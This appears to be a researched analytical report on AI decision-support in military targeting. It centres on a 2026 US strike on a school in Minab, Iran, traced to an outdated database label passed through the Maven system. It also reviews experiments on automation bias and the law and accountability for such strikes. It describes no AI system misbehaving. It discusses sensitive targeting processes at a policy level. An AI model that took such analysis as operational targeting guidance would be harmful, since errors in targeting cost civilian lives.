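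Bloomberg's account in September came from people involved in the internal review. They said that some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, that Maven had cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and that no specialist in civilian harm had assessed the site. The first claim, if true, describes automation bias, but it deserves some caution because officers who approved a disastrous strike have a reason to tell investigators that they trusted Maven.

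In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. He is probably right. No other account contradicts him, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. But even if a person approved the strike, that does not explain the mistake, because the person could have approved it without checking anything.

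CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be true if officers were in a hurry, though they seem to conflict because staff ignored software in one and trusted it too much in the other. Officers short of time had reason to accept recommendations, which let the work continue, and to ignore warnings, because heeding them would have stopped it. Automation bias alone would not predict this, since it should have led them to take the warnings seriously too.

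The role of any language model is less clear. Investigators examined whether AI models were to blame. The *New York Times* reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. There is no public evidence that Claude selected or ranked the school.

### How a wrong record passes through working software

In most of the earlier examples of machine error in targeting, a model mislabelled something, but in Minab the label was wrong before any model used it. American records identify each known site by a "basic encyclopedia" number, under which analysts file what they learn. If one number covered the whole naval compound, someone would have had to create a new record for the school by hand after a wall was built through the middle.

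If an officer asked for IRGC naval sites near Minab, the database would return every entry with that label, including the school. The software would then correctly place the school on the map, give it the value that the staff had set for naval buildings, and find a weapon that could reach it. It is unclear from public accounts whether a model or an ordinary filter put the site among Maven's recommendations, but either would have passed on the same label. Engineers who tested the output against the database would find no mistake, because both would label the school a naval site.

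Another reason a stale record is hard to notice is that stored labels, unlike an image model's, often have no confidence score. A fact that someone checked last week can look the same on the screen as one from 2013, and a date may be the only clue to which is older.

The danger grows with the age of the record. If a fixed share of sites changes to civilian use every year, then:

chance that a military label is still right = (1 − yearly share that changes)^(age in years)

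Suppose 0.5% of the sites on a 1,000-site military target list became civilian each year, a rate invented for this example. Five labels would be wrong after one year, about 34 after seven years, and about 63 after 13 years, the time between the 2013 images and the strike. Software that read every record perfectly could still recommend those 63 sites. Old records were a known problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

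Lowering a site's score to allow for the age of its label would help very little. Suppose the staff values a naval building at 7 points. If the software multiplies that by the 94% chance that a 13-year-old label is still right, the score falls to about 6.6, and the site stays in almost the same place on the list. The calculation counts only what the attacker could gain, so a 6% chance that the building is now a school lowers the score no more than a 6% chance that it is now an empty shed.

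Repetition can make the old label look better supported than it is. If three independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong about one time in a thousand. But if a map, a target list and a strike plan all take their label from one database entry with the same error rate, all three will be wrong one time in ten. An officer who sees "IRGC facility" on three screens may feel that others have confirmed the label.

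New photographs would not necessarily have corrected the mistake either. The *New York Times* reported that the images used were seven years old, according to The Decoder, which dates them to about 2019. The wall and the separate entrance had been there since 2016, so anyone who checked those images for a walled-off building with its own entrance would probably have seen one. A program comparing a 2019 image with one from 2026 would have found no new wall, because it was in both. To detect the change, someone had to compare a recent image with one as old as the label.

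### With a current database, a slower review or no software

Three of the four accounts of the cause can be compared by what each implies would have prevented the strike. Petraeus's remark is too general to test this way.

| Account | With a current database | With a slower review | Without Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti's sources: people missed the school or failed to record it | School comes off the list | Helps if reviewers consult other sources | School probably still on the list |
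| CNN's sources: commanders bypassed warnings | No outdated entry to warn about | Strike avoided if staff recheck the site | Depends on whether the warnings would still appear |
| Bloomberg's sources: staff relied too much on Maven | Maven has no military site there to recommend | Specialists may find the school | Staff spend longer on the list and may notice |

A current database would almost certainly have prevented the attack. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it there as a school. But the correct information already existed in 2019, so collecting more would not have been enough. Someone had to enter the analyst's note in MIDB or connect the two systems.

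It is less certain that a slower review would have helped. Staff had looked at the building several times over the years, presumably under less pressure than in February, and left the entry unchanged. More time with the same record would probably have led to the same conclusion. Reviewers needed to check other sources. At five minutes per target, searching online for 1,000 sites takes about 83 hours, or roughly one shift for ten people. Such a search would miss schools with no website or map label, but this school had both.

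Specialists in civilian harm could have provided another independent check. They work with commanders on planning, make sure that targets are military, and help draw up no-strike lists, which include schools (NPR report carried by WYSU, 2026). Hegseth cut these teams by 90%. ProPublica interviewed Bryant, a former targeting specialist and senior adviser in the programme, who kept thinking about what might have gone differently. The teams could have missed the school too, but they start by looking for civilians rather than the enemy, so a no-strike list is less likely to contain the same mistake as a target list.

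Removing Maven would not have corrected the label. Officers working by hand would have drawn on the same database, and a well-known naval base would probably still have been on their list. Albergotti's sources are right to that extent. But without the software, staff would have needed hours for work that took minutes, and might have prepared fewer targets for the first day. The school might then have been left out of the opening strikes. Even a delay of a day or two could have saved most of the children, since few parents would have sent them to a school beside a naval base under attack.

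Maven therefore probably contributed by speeding up targeting and because people trusted it too much, rather than by making the original mistake. The evidence for misplaced trust is weaker, because it rests on what officials told Bloomberg about what other people were thinking. The evidence for speed is stronger, since Bloomberg's and CNN's sources both describe a rush, but commanders chose the size of the first day's attack. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Whether the new checks would catch a similar mistake depends largely on whether they draw on anything besides the old records.

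## Experiments on machine recommendations and the people who receive them

Officials told Bloomberg that some of the officers behind the Minab strike had trusted Maven too much. Outsiders cannot check this because they do not know what the officers saw. Experiments avoid this because the organisers know which recommendations are wrong. The US Air Force has concentrated on the quality of machines' plans, while psychologists and political scientists have studied how people respond to machines' advice.

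### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote planning software. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, then tried it in simulated combat.

| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
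|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Work out which actions are possible and permissible | Match a weapon or other means to each target | Draft whole courses of action |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | 10 machine plans in 8 seconds, 3 human plans in 16 minutes | Under a minute for machines, about 19 minutes for people |
| Machine accuracy | Errors about as common as people's | Errors about as common as people's | 97% of plans valid for the best tool |
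| Human accuracy | No separate figure | No separate figure | 48% of plans valid |

In DASH 1, battle managers worked through a scenario without help and then faced a similar one with the new tools. They were faster with the tools, and *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force public affairs article, reports that the software also produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, since the unaided round came first. The organisers could have ruled this out by giving half the crews the tools in the first round.

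The speed figures for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude. He also told reporters that some of the machine plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, said the software's error rate was similar to people's.

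Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single fix would have raised this above 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem and one every 0.6 seconds. At 70% validity, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be faulty.

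General Claude wanted a person to check that every plan was viable, but no crew could read 6,000 plans in an hour. Officers would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the share of valid plans among those few matters more than the share among all 6,000. The published results do not include it.

The DASH 3 experiment produced the best-known figures. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, quotes Ohlund as saying that the machines were up to 90% faster than traditional methods.

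The 97% score is from the best of seven tools. The Air Force has not published the other six scores, so outsiders cannot tell how a typical tool compared with a typical crew. Picking the best tool after the test also tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, each with an 85% chance of producing a valid plan, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The highest score would average about 93%, and the tool that got it would probably do worse in a second test.

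### What a "valid" plan leaves out

Henley does not name the judges or explain their criteria. The closest thing to a list of criteria comes from Raft, a software company. According to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, the Air Force evaluated Raft's tools at a DASH event on speed, accuracy, completeness and operator confidence.

The full phrase in the Air Force's account is "viable and tactically valid", which suggests that the judges asked whether forces could carry out the plan and whether the tactics were sound. Ohlund says the software considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the routes. Nothing on that list concerns civilians or the law, unless "risk" includes them. A plan to bomb the missile launcher beside the depot could count as valid if the bomber had enough fuel and a safe route, even with an aid agency's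 staff inside the depot.

The DASH 3 simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97% score is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed a problem from DASH 2, where the tools sometimes chose the wrong sensor for the weather.

Ohlund explained the human score of 48% in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave crews problems outside their normal training, combining air, sea, space and electronic warfare, and had them work under pressure for an hour. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

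The human crews and the machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages including tables of weapon performance. The crews forgot or misremembered some of it. The company with the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and reworked the text so its software could use them. Whether this was an unfair advantage depends on who would do this work in a war, when the data change every day.

DASH 3 is good evidence that well-prepared software can plan better than stressed people when the people face problems they have not trained for. This ability is useful because such problems are common in war. The experiment shows much less about how software compares with an experienced staff planning a familiar air strike with its own data. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that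 forces can carry out.

At least some of the tools probably used large language models, which can invent facts. Ohlund's team saw no invented facts in DASH 3, where the software worked from a fixed set of documents that people had prepared. Ohlund still warned about language models with no training in military jargon and acronyms. A live intelligence feed would be a harder test, because some reports contradict each other and some are false.

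The Air Force continued the experiments in 2026. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed as the crews worked. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results from an experiment in May again showed much faster decisions, but analysts were still studying the data. Neither account includes accuracy figures.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund also describes a possible change to the human role, in which the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the person "will then just make some final decisions". That person would have to catch the bad plans, but more than half the plans that crews wrote in DASH 3 were faulty.

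Checking a plan can be easier than writing one, since an officer who forgot about sensors in his own plan may still spot a wrong sensor in a finished one. The published accounts of DASH do not include the number of faulty plans the crews accepted. According to these accounts, the software in DASH 2 often displayed reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident.

### Random advice about whether to kill

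People can become more confident after receiving worthless advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which a robot gave random advice.

In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one at a time, for 0.65 seconds each. A tick on a photograph meant enemy fighters, and a tilde (~) meant civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered and rated their confidence, a robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. It disagreed in half the rounds, whatever the right answer was. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not learn during the task whether they had been right.

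The researchers tested students in a laboratory, then American adults online. They showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to try to make them take the experiment seriously.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
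| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The students' figures also suggest that about two thirds of their reversals replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58.3% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 18.3 points. If 72.1% of their first answers were right in those rounds, as in the experiment as a whole, then 38.3% of answers changed from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right, because those shares add up to 58.3 and differ by 18.3.

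The test for a decision in effect, described in the first section, compares how often people accept wrong and right advice. The students accepted about 53% of the robot's wrong advice (38.3 ÷ 72.1) and 72% of its right advice (20 ÷ 27.9). They rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, but not nearly often enough to make up for a robot that was guessing.

The same calculation does not work for the online group, because the result contradicts the researchers' finding that those participants also changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. The participants' first answers were probably right more often than usual in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

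It would not have been easy to notice that a partner who disagreed half the time was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have been expected to. Someone who is right 70% of the time and a robot that is right 80% of the time would disagree in 38% of rounds (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or four or five out of 12, which is not very different from six.

Changing an answer could also be reasonable, given what participants believed. On average they were about 55% confident in their first answers, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Anyone who is 55% sure, and thinks an independent adviser is right 80% of the time, should switch when the adviser disagrees. The participants' mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was good at the task, even though it had told them it could be wrong.

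The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine showed its advice in a text box, which is much closer to targeting software.

Participants' confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random. If the Air Force scores tools partly on operator confidence, as the account of Raft's test suggests, a useless tool could do well on that measure.

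Holbrook and colleagues emphasise that they were not modelling real target identification. Their participants had to remember a symbol, and if they forgot it, being more careful could not bring it back. An analyst with enough time can look at another image or ask a colleague, and an officer has legal duties that a volunteer does not. But the volunteers had as long as they liked to decide and were under little stress, which may have made bad advice easier to resist than it would be in combat. The experiment is most relevant to reviewers who have no independent evidence, as in the 20-second checks an Israeli officer described.

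### Knowledge of AI and military training

Some people are more likely than others to follow a machine's bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The experiment also varied whether the adviser was described as highly competent or less so. Kahn is the former Pentagon official who described Claude's role in Maven.

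People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected the results.

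The pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to over-rely on it. But the experiment cannot show what a training course would do, because the researchers measured people's knowledge rather than teaching them, and those who already know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as education. It gives better evidence about the effect of the adviser's description, which the researchers controlled. The Israeli officers who heard that Lavender was 90% accurate had in effect received the favourable description.

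Identifying aircraft is closer to military work than remembering symbols, but most of the participants had never done it professionally. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public, and presents its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The West Point group had a more accurate view of what AI could do and was less susceptible to automation bias.

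This is a reason to think that experiments on students and online volunteers overstate the problem among officers. How much they overstate it is unclear, because a military academy mainly trains future officers, few of whom will have approved a real strike. People who choose a military career may also differ from the public before any training, so the comparison does not prove that training caused the difference.

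The West Point paper also warns that senior commanders can organise work in a way that leads to over-reliance, even if no individual operator has automation bias. Israeli officers described something similar when they said their command no longer required them to check the intelligence behind a name. Researchers cannot detect this kind of over-reliance by testing people one at a time, so the paper suggests experiments on whole teams.

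Advice can also change how officers value lives. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months in command exercises with an assistant, either a talking robot (41 cadets) or a person (21 cadets). The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to the reverse, with about four million.

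After each cadet had chosen, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths. About half changed their choice: 20 of the 41 whose assistant was a robot and 10 of the 21 whose assistant was a person. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Of the 30, 16 ended with their original choice.

This is not clear evidence of automation bias, because the robot and the person had almost the same effect and the dilemma had no agreed right answer. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds without it. The groups were also so small that the true rates for robots and people could differ by about 25 percentage points.

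The result still matters for targeting, where commanders have to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. Many of these cadets changed how they weighed the two after one written recommendation, and again after the next. A targeting system that always presents the military gain first might influence a commander's judgement even if all the facts it presents are correct.

### Rejecting good advice

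People can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a machine that is right. Researchers call a general reluctance to use machine advice "algorithm aversion", and Horowitz and Kahn found a mild form of it among people with little experience of AI. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, the students rejected about 28% of the robot's right answers, by the calculation above.

The Air Force is concerned about this error too. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools after working with them. She judged some of their plans to be "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Her trust was better founded than that of Holbrook's participants because she could examine the plans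 herself.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that people simply average a machine's advice with their own judgment. This habit can lead them to rely on the machine too little or too much. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a building is military, and the machine gives 90%. The average, 60%, is too low if the machine is excellent and has better evidence than the analyst, but if the machine is guessing, the analyst should have stayed at 30%.

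People trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones, according to the same study. But in many of these experiments, participants learn how accurate the machine is because they see the right answer after each round, while officers may get no such feedback after a strike.

How much people lose by rejecting good advice depends on what they do instead. Suppose 48% of officers' own plans are valid, as in DASH 3, and officers replace 20 of every 100 machine plans with their own. The table shows how many of the final 100 plans would be valid with a good tool and with a poor one.

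| What the officers do | Tool with 97% valid plans | Tool with 40% valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every machine plan | 97 | 40 |
| Replace 20 at random | 87 | 42 |
| Replace 20, starting with the faulty ones | 90 | 50 |

With the good tool, even officers who catch all three faulty plans do worse than those who accept everything, because they also replace 17 good plans with weaker ones. With the poor tool, replacing plans helps, and it helps more when officers can tell which ones are faulty. General advice to trust or distrust the software would therefore be wrong for one of these tools. Officers need to know how well the tool they are using performs on the specific task.

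These figures count all errors equally, but some targeting errors are more serious than others. Officers who wrongly reject a strike on a launcher may leave their own troops exposed, but they can often look again an hour later, whereas they cannot undo a strike on a school. An error rate of 3% might be excellent for refuelling plans, but across the 13,000 targets that American forces attacked in Iran, it would mean 390 wrong targets.

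Rejecting a machine's advice can also be more dangerous than following it when the advice is to stop, as with the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike. In Holbrook's experiments, participants were more willing to abandon a judgement of "enemy" than one of "ally", which suggests that people may be more open to advice against killing. But holding fire took participants no extra work, whereas heeding the Minab warnings would have required rechecking.

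## Who decides in law, and who answers for the decision

An officer who follows a machine's bad advice may break the law, because the law of armed conflict makes people responsible for checking a target, whatever advice they received. The main rules on targeting are older than today's machine learning and assume that a person is judging the evidence.

### What the law requires before an attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The launcher beside the depot qualifies while its crew can fire it, but probably not once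 it is an abandoned wreck.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Officers have to estimate both, and the law gives no formula for weighing them.

Before these judgements are made, Article 57 of the protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Each step depends on the quality of intelligence analysis, which Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, considers a neglected part of the subject.

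More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, Germany, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, so the treaty did not bind Israel in Gaza or either side in the 2026 Iran campaign. Those states are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally required. These include distinction, proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions.

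States disagree about some details. The United States had rejected NATO's presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, but the Pentagon moved closer to that presumption when it revised its law of war manual in 2023. If the record on a school is doubtful, the difference could determine whether an officer must look for more evidence of military use before attacking it.

### Judging a commander without hindsight

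In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried General Lothar Rendulic, who had ordered his troops to devastate northern Norway as they retreated. He had expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because it judged his decision by how the situation had appeared to him at the time.

Later courts have made clear that this does not protect a commander who avoids looking. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked in 2003 what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the information available.

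A confidence score can be part of that information, but it rarely answers the whole legal question. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, gives an example in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. Software reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank that poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The 85% could mean several things. The software might be 95% sure that the vehicle is a tank, 95% sure that it belongs to the enemy and 95% sure that it poses a threat, which gives a combined figure of about 86% if the three are independent. Or it might be 85% sure that the vehicle is a tank and have assumed the rest.

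The law does not set a minimum score for an attack. How much certainty an officer needs depends partly on what else the officer could have checked. Suppose a well-calibrated system gives an 84% chance that a building is in military use, and the officer has ten minutes to check yesterday's satellite photograph. Seeing military vehicles would raise the chance to about 95% if they are four times as likely to appear at a military site as at a civilian one. Seeing a playground would lower it to about 10% if playgrounds are 50 times as likely at a civilian site.

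An officer who attacks without opening that photograph has skipped a feasible check that could have reversed the conclusion. An officer who has the same score of 84% but no photograph, and whose troops are under fire from the building, may have done everything feasible before attacking.

The ICRC also considers reliance on a single system's output "unlikely to satisfy" commanders' obligation to assess information from all available sources. It accepts that decision-support software can help commanders, but insists that people must make the legal judgements. A reviewer who sees only a score has more reason to look for a second source than an officer who takes a call from a forward observer, because the officer can question the observer. That difference weakens the possible defence that officers have always acted on single reports.

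### Applying the rules to Minab

The lawyer Joseph Orenstein applied these rules to the school strike in *When Intelligence Fails*, which he wrote for Just Security while the Pentagon was still investigating. He asked separately whether the strike was lawful, whether a war crime took place and whether any individual was guilty.

Orenstein's analysis of distinction starts from the fact that the target was a school. An attack aimed at a civilian object violates the rule on its face, whatever the attacker believed. The United States applies a more lenient test, under which a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful is enough. Orenstein writes that even under that test, a sincere but negligent belief would not make the strike lawful, although it could reduce the blame.

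The officers had some reason to trust the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) record, because no military could function if every officer had to reinvestigate every entry. But this was a fixed site that American satellites could photograph freely, and it had been a school for about ten years. Orenstein finds it hard to reconcile using such an old record with a duty to do everything feasible. Human Rights Watch also concluded in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

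Later reports have weakened the good-faith defence for some of the people involved. CNN's sources say senior commanders received messages that the intelligence needed re-vetting. If so, the commanders had less reason to trust it than the sailors who launched the missiles at coordinates they had been given. Relying on the same wrong record might therefore excuse the sailors but not the commanders.

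Orenstein treats the failure to verify as a separate violation. It would have been a violation even if the building had turned out to be a barracks, because the duty concerns what officers did before the attack. He places the failure in target development, the second phase of the American targeting cycle. Doctrine for that phase requires officers to review intelligence from all sources rather than accept a label inherited from a database. A military lawyer also reviews targets, but a lawyer who saw only the DIA's label would have had no sign that it was wrong.

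The false label would also have distorted the proportionality assessment. An officer who believed the building was an empty military facility would have expected few civilian deaths and so would have judged the attack proportionate.

According to Orenstein, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If anyone in the American chain of command could see the first impact and still stop the next missile, that person had to reconsider the attack. If staff had programmed all the missiles in advance and no one could stop them, the question is whether that plan took enough care to protect civilians.

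Customary law also required Iran, as the defending side, to take feasible steps to keep civilians away from military objectives. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, the editor introducing Boothby (2026) asks why Iranians would put a school next to a military facility, and Amnesty International (2026) called on Iran to take such steps. Even if Iran violated this duty, American officers still had to verify the target.

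### Mistake, recklessness and war crime

American officials have mostly answered the narrower accusation of a deliberate attack. Lawfare reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth both said the United States would not "deliberately target" a school. If true, that rules out a knowing attack on children, but it does not show that officers took feasible precautions.

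The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilian objects. It generally requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. Orenstein concludes that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school.

The UN fact-finding mission did see grounds for a war crime. It considered a different offence, launching an indiscriminate attack, and relied on recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. In March, Amnesty International had also argued that a reckless attack would require a war crimes investigation. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while Orenstein follows the Rome Statute's stricter view.

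The mission's view is easier to defend now than it was in March. A commander who had heard the records were unreliable but approved the strikes anyway to save time was taking a known risk. But Orenstein thought command responsibility would be hard to prove unless someone had warned commanders specifically about the misclassification, and the reported warnings were apparently more general.

Neither the United States nor Iran was a party to the Rome Statute when the missiles hit, so the International Criminal Court would ordinarily have no jurisdiction. Orenstein sees a more realistic route to prosecution in Article 92 of the American military code, which makes dereliction of duty a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it through negligence or by choice, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

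Article 92 applies only to people in uniform. An officer at Central Command who failed to check the site could be charged under it, but a civilian analyst who left the entry unchanged or a contractor who designed a misleading screen could not. Even a successful prosecution might therefore fail to address the earlier causes.

### Weapons policy and software that only recommends

These legal duties apply to an attack no matter what software the attackers used. The rules for testing and approving the software in advance are less complete.

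The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon requires both kinds to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo realistic testing. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

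The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although people often say it does. "Appropriate" can mean less direct control for a system that shoots down incoming missiles than for one that attacks buildings.

Software such as the Maven Smart System is hard to classify. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons covers systems that find, rank and point out possible targets for an operator. A gun with a built-in camera that does this clearly meets the definition. A program on a distant server may do the same work, but it has no weapon of its own, and armies also use it for supplies and mapping. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is not a weapon system.

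The case for including Maven is strongest for artillery, because the software can send the fire order automatically once a person approves. The map, the approval button and the gun then work much like a single system. Maven is less closely connected to the weapon when staff print its list and plan air strikes separately, but a wrong entry can kill just as many people.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states party to it to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether recommendation software counts as any of these. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems and found that both affect the human role in targeting. States have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer than decision-support systems.

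The UN talks on autonomous weapons have taken place in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2023 states told the expert group there to draft elements of a possible agreement and to report in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Human Rights Watch was still calling for a new treaty in its *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delivered in April with Harvard's human rights clinic. Such a treaty could leave out software like Lavender, which only proposes targets.

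A separate UN process covers military AI more broadly. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution affirming that international law applies to AI in the military domain, though such resolutions do not bind states. For further exchanges in June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would cover AI recommendations, but states would have to define "basis". Depending on the definition, it could apply to any list that AI helped to sort, or only to targets that no other evidence supports.

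American lawmakers face the same gap. At one hearing, according to Senator Mark Kelly's office, a witness named Marks said that any commander who deploys these systems must comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly doubted that the law was clear about them. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Kelly says that Congress has set no clear statutory framework for AI in lethal operations, while Representative Rob Wittman says he is confident that a person remains in the loop.

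Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none from the Pentagon or a company that builds software for such decisions.

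The witnesses' concern is consistent with the experiments in which people accepted random advice, but their testimony is not evidence of how Maven's users behave. The commission can hold hearings but cannot advance bills, so any change in the law would have to come from other parts of Congress.

### Who should answer

The simplest position is that the officer who approves an attack is fully responsible for it. That officer had the authority to refuse, and making one person responsible gives that person a strong reason to check. The ICRC supports part of this position, holding that responsibility for legal judgements cannot pass to a machine. But it assigns that responsibility to individuals together with their commanders and other superiors.

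It is hard to justify holding an officer fully responsible for a mistake the officer had no fair chance to discover. Suppose an officer has one minute for each target, and a false record appears on the screen with no date or source. Punishing the officer would not correct the database, and the next officer would see the same false record. Supporters of full responsibility can answer that an officer who cannot check a target should refuse to approve it. This is convincing if refusal is a real option. If a commander punishes refusals or sets a pace that makes checking impossible, much of the responsibility moves to the commander.

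Others therefore want to hold more people responsible. Orenstein writes that Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander shared the duty to verify the Minab target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI systems can entrench existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make legal judgements. The American internal report reportedly blamed human error and denied that the technology was the cause. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* doubts that human error and technology can be separated so neatly, since software affects how people process intelligence.

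When many people share responsibility for a decision, there is a danger that none of them will be held accountable. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. At Minab, an analyst could say that he flagged the change in 2019, an engineer that the software displayed the record correctly, and a lawyer that the DIA had already classified the site. A commander could say that he relied on all of them.

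An inquiry can avoid this by asking what each person had a duty to do, instead of dividing a fixed amount of blame among them, so that one person's failure does not excuse another's.

| Person | What the person could have done | Evidence an inquiry would need |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the record | Correct the entry | Who received the 2019 note |
| Manager of the databases | Make sure that corrections reached the target list | Whether managers knew the two tools had no link |
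| Software designer | Show the age and source of each label | What the reviewers' screens displayed |
| Approving officer | Check another source or refuse | Time spent and files opened |
| Senior commander | Allow time for re-vetting | Who received the warnings, and what they did next |

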